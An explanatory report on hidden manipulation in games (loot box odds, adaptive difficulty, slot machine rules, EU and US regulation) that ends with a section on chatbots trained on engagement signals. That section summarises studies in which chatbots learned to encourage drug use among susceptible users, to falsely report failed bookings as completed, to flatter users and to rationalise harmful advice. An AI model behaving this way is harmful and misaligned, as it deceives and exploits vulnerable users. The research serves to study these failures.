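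The FTC alleged that HoYoverse had misled players about their odds of winning "five-star" prizes and about how much they would have to spend to get one. It also alleged that the company had marketed the game to children and collected their personal information without parental consent. HoYoverse said many of the allegations were inaccurate, but it settled the case, so no court has ruled on them.

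The price was hard to see because players did not pay for draws in dollars. They bought Genesis Crystals, exchanged them for Primogems, and spent 160 Primogems on each draw. The smallest pack contained 60 crystals and cost $0.99, so a player who wanted one draw had to buy three packs and had 20 crystals left over.

The odds were also easy to misread. Each draw had a 0.6% chance of a five-star prize, or 1.6% on average with the pity system, as in the earlier $125 example. But the company's advertising featured a particular character, and for most of the game's life a player's first five-star prize had only a 50% chance of being that character. A player who missed was guaranteed the character the next time. On average, then, it took 1.5 five-star prizes, or

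1.5 × (1 / 0.016) ≈ 94 draws

At about $2 a draw, this comes to $188, and the unluckiest players needed 180 draws, or $360. A player could read an accurate figure of 1.6% and still underestimate the character's cost by a third. The FTC's complaint concerned this kind of misunderstanding. The FTC did not accuse HoYoverse of secretly changing the odds, which South Korea's regulator found Nexon had done.

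The settlement order requires HoYoverse to:

- get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16
- let players buy loot boxes directly with real money if it also sells them for virtual currency
- disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies
- delete personal information it collected from children under 13, unless a parent consents to its keeping it

The direct-purchase rule is the most unusual of these because it lets players avoid the confusing currencies. However, the order applies to only one company, which can still sell draws to adults at any odds it discloses.

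States can go further under their own gambling laws. In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, alleging that its loot boxes were illegal gambling. Players can resell the items they win, some for large sums, so the comparison with gambling is much easier to make than it is for Genshin Impact. Valve contested the suit.

### A Brazilian ruling, new age ratings and nine companies

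European gaming sites also reported a ruling against Blizzard in June 2026, but the court was in Brazil. Alves (2026), in *Justiça do DF condena big techs e empresas de jogos*, identifies it as a children's court in the Federal District, the area around Brasília. ANCED, an association of children's rights centres, had sued a long list of companies. Blizzard was ordered to pay about $3.5 million over loot boxes in Hearthstone, Overwatch and Call of Duty, according to GameZone's *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026).

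The companies that run app stores and consoles owe more than most game makers. The court ordered Apple and Microsoft to pay 50 million reais each and Google and Sony 40 million each, compared with 15 million for Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends. Mognon (2026), in *Justiça condena Steam, PlayStation, Xbox e mais empresas*, puts the total at 298 million reais.

The judge held that selling loot boxes to children was already unlawful before Brazil passed a specific law on the practice in 2025, because it violated the constitution and general child and consumer protection laws. Nexon is arguing the opposite in Seoul. The companies in the Brazilian case must also add warnings, odds, age checks and refunds within 90 days of the ruling becoming final. They can still appeal, so players may wait years for these changes. The ruling has no legal force in Europe, and it concerned exposing children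 to something like gambling, not false odds.

Also in June 2026, PEGI, the age-rating system used in much of Europe, began rating games with paid random items at least 16. This moved the football game EA Sports FC up from PEGI 3, as Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*. Parents can see from the new rating that a game sells random items, but not what the odds are.

On 30 September the EU's network of national consumer authorities took action against nine companies over in-game currencies. Wagner (2026), in *European Consumer Protection Agencies Take Action Game Companies With Ingame Purchases*, names them as Activision Blizzard King, Crytek, InnoGames, Mojang, Plarium, PLR, Riot, Supercell and Ubisoft. In March 2025 the network had published principles for these currencies, including that players should see prices in real money. The authorities want the companies to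 follow existing EU law, but have not accused them of changing any player's odds.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed more specific rules in the *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to the Act's explanatory memorandum, the directive predates in-app purchases and the "data and attention economy". Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, whereas the new regulation would apply directly in all 27.

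The Act is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still amend or reject it.

Three of its articles would treat adults and minors differently:

| Article | Adults | Players under 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14: virtual currencies | Companies must show what an item costs in real money | Paid currencies are also off until a parent approves |
| 15: paid random rewards | Companies must publish the odds and offer an off switch | Companies may not sell them |
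| 16: paying to win or progress | Companies may keep selling these advantages | Companies may not sell them |

The stricter rules would apply if a game is directed at minors or if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18.

Article 14 covers anything priced in a currency that players buy. If a game sells 1,000 coins for €10, or 12,000 for €100 as a special offer, a sword priced at 1,000 coins could seem to cost €8.33 at the bulk rate. Under the Act, companies would have to leave out bulk bonuses and promotions when they calculate the price in euros, so the game would show €10. Loyalty points are exempt.

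Article 15 would cover loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs, which the Act calls "paid-for variable reward systems". Companies would have to show which types of item a player can win and the odds of each. Adults could also switch the whole system off.

Articles 14 and 15 are more useful together than either would be alone, because a player needs both the price in euros and the odds to work out what a prize costs on average. If a draw costs €2 and has a 0.6% chance of a prize, dividing the price by the odds gives an average cost of about €333, assuming there is no pity system. Few players will do this calculation, and the Act does not appear to require companies to do it for them.

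The rule may also be looser than South Korea's. Korean companies must give separate odds for every item within a grade, while the EU rule refers to types of item. If a company could treat all "epic" items as one type, it could publish a 5% chance of an epic item without revealing that the most popular one has a 0.1% chance. South Korea's regulator also expects companies to show players their own odds when odds vary by player, which a duty to publish "the odds" does not clearly require.

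Personalised odds might fall under another part of the Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing based on profiling, but only when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A company that halves a heavy spender's odds doubles what that person pays per prize on average, but the price of each draw stays the same, so lawyers could argue about whether this is personalised pricing. Publishing one set of odds and using another would be easier to punish, because the Act keeps the existing ban on misleading customers.

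Article 16 would stop companies from selling minors competitive advantages or faster progress, including ways past artificial difficulty walls. Companies could still build these walls, but they would have less reason to build one for a player who can't pay to get past it. This would remove one worry about the Electronic Arts method, that a company could deliberately give players a harder board and then sell them help. It is less clear whether the Act covers hidden difficulty at all.

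**Article 17** covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as engagement streaks and notifications the player did not trigger. Adults could turn these features off, and the Commission could later add to the list without a new law. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

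An off switch helps only people who find it and want to use it. People who spend too much on loot boxes may be the least likely to switch them off. Companies would also have a reason to hide the switch, though Article 29 would ban any interface design that undermines compliance with these rules.

A less conspicuous change could matter more for hidden manipulation. Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", and Article 3(3) makes clear that these include continuing to use a service, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company that tricked people into playing longer could therefore break the law even if the players never bought anything. The EU's lawyers had already read the old directive this way, but a binding rule would be harder to dispute.

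### Who would enforce it

Belgium's experience suggests that these rules will do little unless somebody checks that games comply. National authorities now enforce consumer law. The Act would also let the Commission investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, member states would have to allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

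If a company had €2 billion in worldwide turnover, €300 million of it in the affected countries, the Commission could fine it up to €120 million. The maximum national fine could be as low as €12 million.

The power to investigate may matter as much as the size of the fines, as it did in the Nexon case. An EU rule on odds would be much more useful if the Commission regularly asked companies for their settings and draw records instead of just checking that a percentage appeared on the screen.

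Companies probably won't have to comply with the rules before 2028. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, and EU negotiations on a law this broad often take more than a year.

### Objections from the industry and replies from consumer groups

Two European trade associations, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, warned on the day of the proposal that the Act would be "game over for the European games industry" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). The heads of Supercell and King also objected a day later. King's president, Todd Green, said that Europe's more than 1,000 mobile studios faced "dramatic consequences" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players*, 2026). Both Supercell and King's parent group are among the nine companies facing action over their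 currencies, so they have a stake in the outcome.

The trade associations' best argument is that the Act would in practice treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at minors. This may be an exaggeration. Petrov explains that the draft counts age ratings as evidence of a game's audience alongside marketing and account data, so a company could still show that a PEGI 16 game is mainly for adults.

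If the associations are right, though, the Act would conflict with the new age ratings. A game that sells loot boxes now gets at least a PEGI 16 rating, but a PEGI 16 rating would make selling them illegal. A publisher would need a PEGI 18 rating to keep selling card packs in a football game, and would still have to refuse any player it knew to be under 18.

Germany's industry association complains that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds, which is a fair criticism of the law's design. The FTC's order against HoYoverse sets the limit at 16 and lets parents consent, while the EU proposal would let parents unlock virtual currency but not loot boxes. Under the EU proposal, a 17-year-old with a parent's permission could buy coins but not spend them on a card pack.

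Other problems are more practical. Many games have both teenage and adult players, and it is unclear how such a game should handle items that players must buy to make progress, or whether a teenager whose currency is switched off could spend the coins they already have. Publishers may prefer to change a game everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version, in which case the Act would also affect players elsewhere.

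The European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the proposal as a way to give people back control of their time and money, but it had asked for more. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (March 2026) called for a ban, not limited to minors, on paid loot boxes, pay-to-win and premium currencies. The checklist described loot boxes and pay-to-win as a "gateway from gaming to gambling".

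A British government review in 2022 found that loot boxes were associated with gambling-related harms but did not establish that they caused them. The link may instead exist because people who already have a gambling problem buy more loot boxes. Whether loot boxes are a gateway to gambling matters more for the bans than for the rules on disclosing odds and prices. Customers need those disclosures in either case, because they can't judge a purchase without knowing what they are likely to get.

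### Britain asks for parental permission

The same review concluded that loot boxes did not meet the legal definition of gambling, so Britain left the industry to write its own guidance, which appeared in July 2023. The government then paid for research on whether the guidance worked and published the discouraging results on 4 December 2026. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), 45% of the nearly 2,500 children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes. A third of parents lacked a basic understanding of what loot boxes were.

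The government now says that no child should have access to loot boxes without the permission of a parent who understands the risks. It has published a plan for better age checks, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. The trade body Ukie agreed to push the industry to carry it out. Ukie's chief executive said that parental controls, spending limits and age ratings were already helping parents.

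The government's own survey gives reason to doubt that parental permission will be enough, because a parent who doesn't know what a loot box is can't give informed permission to buy one. Widely available parental controls have not solved this problem so far. The announcement also sets no deadline and no penalty for companies that ignore the plan.

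## Why rules forbid adaptive slot machines but not adaptive games

Britain's decision that loot boxes are not gambling affects both who needs a licence and which software must follow gambling regulators' rules on how results are chosen. Those rules don't cover video games. An online slot game that adjusted its odds to keep people playing, as the Electronic Arts puzzle game adjusted its boards, would be illegal in Britain.

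### What a slot machine may not do

A slot machine's hold is the share of the money wagered that it keeps. Its theoretical hold follows from the odds and the prizes, and its actual hold depends on what customers win. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires machines to have a theoretical payback of at least 75% on every wager, and to determine results only by chance, skill or both. Machines also "must not alter any function of the device based on the actual hold percentage". If a machine designed to keep 8% has kept only 3% after customers had a lucky weekend, it can't lower their odds to make up the difference.

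The British standard for online games of chance, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7*, is blunter: "Adaptive behaviour (that is, a compensated game) is not permitted." The Commission defines a compensated game as one that adjusts the chance of winning according to earlier payouts or takings. Its guidance also prohibits any automatic or manual intervention that changes the odds during play. This applies whatever the motive, so a company can't secretly improve the odds for a customer who is about to leave. It is less clear whether a published pity system would be legal. Its odds rise because of earlier losses, but the guidance allows bonus features with different rules if random events trigger them.

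A British gambling operator that wants to change a game's odds must normally take the game offline first and then display a notice such as "new odds". A term stating that "game rules may be changed at any time" is not acceptable, though many video games have similar terms.

Nevada does allow some personalisation. A machine may use facts about a customer, including how much business they do with the casino, to decide which games to offer them. The regulation doesn't require every customer's menu to have the same average payout, so a casino could perhaps steer its heavy spenders towards games that pay back less. But each of those games would still have to meet the 75% minimum.

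Casinos give up little by accepting these rules, because over enough plays a machine with fixed odds will keep close to the share of bets it was designed to keep. A games company that accepted the same rules would lose the extra playing time that adaptation produced in the trials.

### Near misses on the pay line

In 1989 Nevada had to decide whether to allow slot machines that misled players without changing their odds. Universal, a Japanese-owned manufacturer, sold machines whose computer put jackpot symbols on the pay line, the line where winning combinations count, much more often than random selection would. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, the machines paid out no more often than others, but players saw more losses that looked like narrow misses.

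Ed Allen, a technical official at the state's Gaming Control Board, objected that this kept sophisticated players from working out the odds for themselves. Suppose a jackpot needs the same symbol on three reels, and each reel shows it once in 20 spins. A patient player could count the symbols and calculate the odds of a jackpot as 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000. If the computer replaces ordinary losses with near misses until each reel shows the symbol once in five spins, the same calculation gives 1 in 125, although the real odds are still 1 in 8,000.

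Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, replied that every manufacturer used near misses. A lawyer for its competitor International Game Technology admitted that his company put "subliminal inducements" above and below the pay line, but said it had not "toyed with the pay line". Schreck thought the two practices differed only in degree.

The Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against Universal and ordered it to alter nearly 10% of Nevada's 122,000 slot machines by the end of the year. Robert Peccole, who voted against the order, thought Universal's computers were the future. He also pointed out that the commission was declaring the machines basically illegal but leaving them in casinos for months.

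Schreck was right that the difference was one of degree. Still, the pay line is where a machine shows the result of a bet, so it is sensible for regulators to require accuracy there. Britain now explicitly bans replacing one losing result with another that looks closer to a win. Publishing the odds for loot boxes doesn't address this problem, because a prize wheel could stop one place short of the best prize every time the player didn't win it, and the published odds would still be correct.

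### Opening up the machine

Nevada has its regulators check whether a machine is fair instead of relying on players to find out. The Gaming Control Board can demand two working models of a new machine and take them apart at the manufacturer's expense. Its laboratory then writes an explanation of how the machine works, and the manufacturer must confirm or correct it under penalty of perjury.

The board's chair can also order a casino trial of up to 180 days and extend it by 90 days. The manufacturer can't modify the machine during the trial without written permission. In Nevada's alternative trial for innovative machines, participating casinos must tell customers that the product is not yet final. Activision kept its matchmaking tests secret because knowing about them might change how people played, but Nevada evidently doesn't consider that a good enough reason not to tell customers.

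Private laboratories do some of the inspection. They can't have a financial interest in any manufacturer or help to design its products, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board must approve their methods. They have to examine the source code, because the outcome can be manipulated at several points, even if the random number generator is perfect. The board's *Technical Policies for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment*, written for an earlier version of the rules, lists the usual steps: the software requests random numbers, converts them into usable values, matches those values to symbols, evaluates the symbols and displays the result.

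The laboratory must also attest that the code it read produces materially the same software as the version it tested. It records a digital signature for each file. Altering a file changes its signature, so an inspector can later check whether a casino is running the approved version. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission to change the software that determines wins and losses, but usually not to change the graphics or sound.

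Nevada also requires every possible outcome to be available on every play. The MapleStory cube would presumably have broken this rule, since some of its most popular results could never appear.

A metering system can record what a machine takes in and pays out once it is in use. Suppose a machine should return 92% of each $1 bet on average, and a single payout has a standard deviation of $10. The standard error of its average payout after n plays is $10/√n. After 10,000 plays, that is 10 cents, so a return of 87% would be hard to detect. After a million plays, it is 1 cent, and an 87% return would be five standard errors too low.

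Payout records are much worse at revealing a compensated game. A machine that secretly adjusts its odds to return 92% will record a payout very close to 92%, possibly closer than a machine with fixed odds would. The records are also poor at revealing a machine that favours some customers at the expense of others. This is a strong reason to inspect the code as well as the results.

### Which rules reach difficulty and matchmaking

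The rules for video games deal much better with paid prizes than with difficulty or opponents. The table applies them to three things a company might do without telling players. Nobody seems to have tested the "arguable" entries in court.

| Rule | Cutting the odds of a paid prize | Making a level harder | Choosing opponents to affect quitting or spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's disclosure law | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
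| US law on deceptive and unfair practices | Covered if the company published different odds | Arguable | Arguable |
| Current EU consumer law | Covered if the company published different odds | Arguable | Arguable |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Probably covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 16 (proposed) | Not covered | Covers only selling minors a way past it | Covers only selling minors an advantage |

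South Korea has the most detailed rules on dynamic probabilities, but they apply only to random items that players pay for. They don't cover opponents or puzzle boards, even if the player bought the life needed to attempt the board. The country's Fair Trade Commission could still try to apply its general ban on deceiving consumers. However, its case against Nexon relied on a false statement by the company, and a company that never mentions difficulty hasn't made a false statement about it.

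In the United States, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company that doesn't mention adjusting a game's difficulty is harder to challenge on this ground than one that falsely denies it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Players can't avoid an adjustment they can't see, and small losses across millions of people can add up to a substantial injury. The dispute would probably be over benefits, because the company could point to the players for whom it made the game easier.

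EU law has a similar gap. It bans leaving out information that customers need for a decision, and the EU's lawyers count continuing to use a service as a decision. But the ban applies to "commercial practices", and a company could argue that a level's difficulty is part of the product. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes widening the term to cover all online designs and interactions, and stating explicitly in the law that exploiting "digital asymmetry" breaches professional diligence. Both changes would make it easier to make a case against hidden difficulty adjustment.

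The Commission's proposal would instead prohibit every trader, under Article 10, from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Existing EU law on online platforms defines an online interface as any software, including apps. Under that definition, Article 10 could cover the whole game, but a narrower definition limited to buttons and menus would exclude hidden difficulty. A regulator would still have to show that a particular adjustment was likely to deceive or manipulate people. The Commission could make this easier by adding hidden adjustments to the Act's blacklist of deceptive designs, which it could do without a new law.

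Article 16 is clearer but narrower, because it restricts only what companies sell to minors. It would not stop a company from secretly making a level harder to keep a teenager playing, or from selling an adult a way past such a level. It would also cover Activision's patented matchmaking only partly. The company couldn't sell a 15-year-old a better weapon, but it could match that player with someone wearing an attractive costume and then sell the costume.

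Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the Digital Fairness Act has no exclusion for gambling. Unless lawmakers add one, as the lottery association wants, gambling companies would have to follow both the new consumer rules and the technical standards for gambling. Games companies would have to follow only the consumer rules.

### The lawsuit over Electronic Arts' sports games

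A court could have answered some of these questions in Zajonc v. Electronic Arts, filed in California in November 2020. Three customers alleged that the company secretly made matches harder in the Ultimate Team modes of its FIFA, Madden and NHL games so that players would buy more packs. In these modes, people build a team from athletes they win in random packs.

According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, the plaintiffs claimed that the software made athletes perform worse than their listed abilities implied, so a customer whose expensive striker kept missing would buy more packs in search of a better one. They called this a "self-perpetuating cycle" in the complaint.

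The plaintiffs based their claim on technology that Electronic Arts had patented. The company said the technology was meant to keep players from getting bored or frustrated, as GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* reported. The patent and the company's trial of difficulty adjustment in its puzzle game made the accusation plausible, but neither showed that the software was in the sports games.

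The plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed the case on 11 February 2021, according to the court record cited in PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says the company gave the plaintiffs detailed technical information and access to its engineers, which confirmed that Ultimate Team contained no such system. EA acknowledged owning the patent but said the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be", and that it would not use the technology to help or hinder anyone in online multiplayer in any of its games.

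The dismissal is decent evidence in Electronic Arts' favor, because the plaintiffs would have had good reason to continue if the engineers had shown them something suspicious. But the explanation for the withdrawal comes from the company, which did not publish the technical information. No court ruled on whether the alleged system existed or whether it would have been illegal.

The plaintiffs probably could not have settled the question from outside. They could have timed an athlete's sprints over hundreds of matches, but tiredness, connection delays and the opponent's tactics also affect sprint times. If the software intervened only when someone seemed ready to buy, they would also have had to guess which matches to compare. A few conversations with engineers apparently did more to settle the question than years of argument among players.

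Those conversations were much weaker than a gambling inspection in other ways. The public doesn't know whether the plaintiffs saw the source code, or whether anyone checked that it matched the software on customers' consoles. Electronic Arts can also change its games with an update, but if it added the system later, its public denial would be a specific false statement that a regulator could punish.

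### Should games get different treatment?

The usual reason for treating games differently is that they pay no cash. A gambler may keep betting to win back lost money, whereas someone who fails a puzzle has no money to recover. This is a good reason not to require a casino licence for every puzzle game, but a weaker reason to let the seller hide what it is doing. People also pay for extra lives, boosters and better athletes in the hope of winning, and the company that takes their money controls how likely they are to win, whereas a slot machine has to pay back 75% on average.

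Adaptation can also help players, which is the better argument against copying the gambling rules unchanged. If the British ban on adaptive behaviour had applied to video games, it would have outlawed the easier boards that Ascarza and colleagues studied and Hamlet's well-timed health packs.

A narrower rule could let games adapt to a player's skill but forbid them to change difficulty or opponents because of what the player has spent or might buy. Regulators could also require companies to tell players that a game adapts. Similarly, Nevada already requires slot machines that involve skill to indicate prominently that skill affects the result.

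Companies could get around a ban on using spending data by using something that predicts spending. For example, a company could base difficulty on how much people had played recently and choose a cut-off that caught its biggest spenders. An inspector would therefore need to compare the boards that spenders and non-spenders received, as well as read the code.

Nevada's system of approving fixed software would also be difficult to apply to adaptive games. A slot machine can run the same approved files for years, but a game may add levels every week and recalculate how likely players are to quit whenever new data arrives. An inspector could therefore learn little from last month's file signature about the difficulty a player faces today.

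## How a chatbot can learn manipulation from engagement signals

An inspector examining an adaptive game can look for a win rate, a matchmaking rule or a table of odds that somebody decided to vary. A chatbot may have no such setting. It can treat users differently because its training made some replies more likely in some conversations, possibly without anyone at the company asking for that.

### From a user's reaction to the next reply

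Engagement signals can shape a chatbot through A/B tests, reward models and reinforcement learning. Meta has used all three on the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters.

In its A/B tests, Meta typically gave a new version to 10% of users and the current version to another 10%. After a week, it compared how often and how much each group chatted. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch beat the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% in how often people chatted and 19.4% in how much they chatted.

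Developers can't use a week-long test of a whole model to score a single reply, so they train reward models on past reactions. One of Meta's reward models predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. A company can have its chatbot draft several replies to the same message, score them all, and either show the user the highest-scoring one or keep it as an example for later training.

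Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. After many rounds, the chatbot produces such replies without a reward model to pick them.

All this has a close parallel in the puzzle game whose boards Electronic Arts adjusted to keep people playing:

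| | Electronic Arts' puzzle game | Chatbot trained on engagement signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system observes | The level, the attempt and the last result | The conversation, and sometimes stored facts about the user |
| What it changes | The starting layout of the board | The content and tone of the reply |
| What counts as success | More rounds before the player quits | More messages, return visits or thumbs-ups |
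| What it can choose from | 100 layouts | Anything the model can write |
| Where the resulting rule is | In a table of target win rates | Spread across billions of numbers inside the model |

Electronic Arts' designers also left some details of the rule to software, which calculated when players should lose. But they allowed it to change only the layout, and they could look up the win rate it had set for the third attempt at level 40. A company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations sets the goal but not the method. The chatbot might learn to tell good jokes, but it might also learn to flatter users or reproach them when they try to leave.

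A case like the one against Nexon, which drew on internal documents, would be much harder to bring against a company whose chatbot had learned flattery from users' thumbs-ups. The company might have no such documents, because no employee chose the tactic.

### Chai Research picks the replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, described an early public experiment of this kind in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a small language model fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. Paying people to judge which replies were engaging would have been slow, so the researchers relied on what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept sending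 messages afterwards, or if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.

The researchers trained a reward model on tens of millions of recorded conversation fragments to predict these reactions. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message and the reward model picked one. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot itself, but planned to try reinforcement learning later.

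Using a reward model to pick from four drafts can make manipulative replies much more common. Suppose one draft in five is manipulative and the reward model always scores those highest. The user then gets a manipulative reply whenever at least one of the four drafts is manipulative, which happens 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% of the time.

Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with an unassisted chatbot over 30 days, giving each to a separate group of new users:

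| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise would take retention from, say, 10% to 13%. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. People apparently came back more for replies that satisfied them than for ones that only kept them typing. A company that cares about retention therefore has some reason not to prolong every conversation, much as King had a reason to make level 65 easier.

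The experiment is good evidence that a company can raise engagement by selecting replies according to users' reactions. It does not show manipulation, because Irvine and colleagues did not examine which kinds of reply the reward model scored highly or whether users were better off. The exact figures also deserve some caution, since the published paper has the placeholder "X%" in place of one result.

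### Why a susceptible 2% can be enough

Irvine and colleagues trained one reward model on all users' reactions. A chatbot trained this way could still learn to use a manipulative tactic that works on only a few people if it can recognise them. Otherwise, the tactic would annoy most users and lower the average score.

In an invented example, honest replies please 70% of all users. Manipulative replies please 95% of a susceptible 2% of users, but only 60% of the rest.

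| Whom the chatbot manipulates | Calculation | Users pleased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 95% | 60.7% |
| Nobody | 70% | 70.0% |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% | 70.5% |

Training that rewards a chatbot for pleasing users favours targeting. In an A/B test, the targeted version would look slightly better. With about 130,000 ratings per version, the company would usually detect the half-point gain, and it would have good reason to release that version.

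The chatbot doesn't need to be good at spotting susceptible users, either. If a fraction q of the people it manipulates are susceptible, manipulation pleases 95q + 60(1 − q) percent of them. This is more than the 70% pleased by honest replies when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. Training could therefore favour a chatbot that manipulates two ordinary users for every susceptible one.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training can produce this kind of targeting. Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, had it talk to new simulated users, and repeated the process.

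The experiments used four settings. Simulated users discussed temptations such as drugs with a therapy-style chatbot, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on trying something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions. At first, all the users in each setting gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the political one was agreeing with extreme views. The booking chatbot, whose booking tool always failed, learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

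The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to give the 2% this encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. It was shown a short description of each user, which helped because the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints.

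### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues found that adding standard safety data while the chatbot learned from users did little to stop the harmful advice, although it improved the chatbot's scores on general safety tests. In some runs, safety data made up as much as 75% of the training material.

Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it also led the chatbot to switch from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter detected lies more easily than nudges, so the nudges stayed in the training data and received good ratings.

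A company that removes a bad difficulty rule from a game can be confident that the rule is gone. But if it removes one tactic from a chatbot's training, the reward for the result remains, and further training may produce another tactic that earns it.

The developer also can't find out what the chatbot is doing simply by asking it. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning) and caution that such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

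The study had no real users. According to the paper, testing this on people would have been very expensive and perhaps unethical, and the advice setting was unrealistic. Most conversations were very short. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable and did not make the chatbot significantly more harmful. The experiment therefore shows little about the slow manipulation that might develop over months with an AI companion.

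### Targeting a few people or lowering the bar for everyone

Later research suggests that targeting depends on what the chatbot can see. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied only the share of these users, from zero to 50%. Then they showed the trained chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

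Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training with no validation-seeking users barely changed this figure, but each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users raised it by three or four points. The chatbot still distinguished at-fault posters from those in the right as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with posters in both groups.

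Asking the chatbot to be honest hardly helped. Across the main training runs, the rise was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who didn't ask.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found, but only when they told the chatbot during training what each user wanted. The chatbot then sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

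The invented example helps explain the difference. A chatbot that can't tell users apart has to choose one policy for all of them. It does best by staying honest when only 2% are susceptible, but by manipulating everybody when more than 29% are. Real training apparently changes behaviour gradually rather than at a threshold, since Zhang and colleagues saw the effect when 24.6% of users wanted validation. The result is more like Nexon's cube, which got worse for every player at once, than like personalised odds. Users who compared their conversations would find that the chatbot treated them alike.

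Real chatbots probably fall between these cases. Few people say that they want flattery, but a long conversation or a stored profile may reveal it.

### When training makes the tendency stronger

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising for a reward makes a chatbot agree more with users' mistakes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In a simplified version of their result, p is the chance that the original model agrees with a false belief, g is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. After training, the chance of agreement is

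p × e^(βg) / [p × e^(βg) + (1 − p)]

If p is 20% and βg is 2, agreement rises to 65%. If the reward model prefers corrections by the same margin, so that βg is −2, agreement falls to about 3%. So a reward based on people's preferences doesn't always produce flattery. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and used public reward models to score agreement and correction. On average, agreement scored higher than correction for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions and lower for the rest.

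In the formula, the result also depends on how often the original model agrees, because a chatbot can learn only from replies that it sometimes writes. If the original model agrees 0.1% of the time, the same training raises this to only 0.7%.

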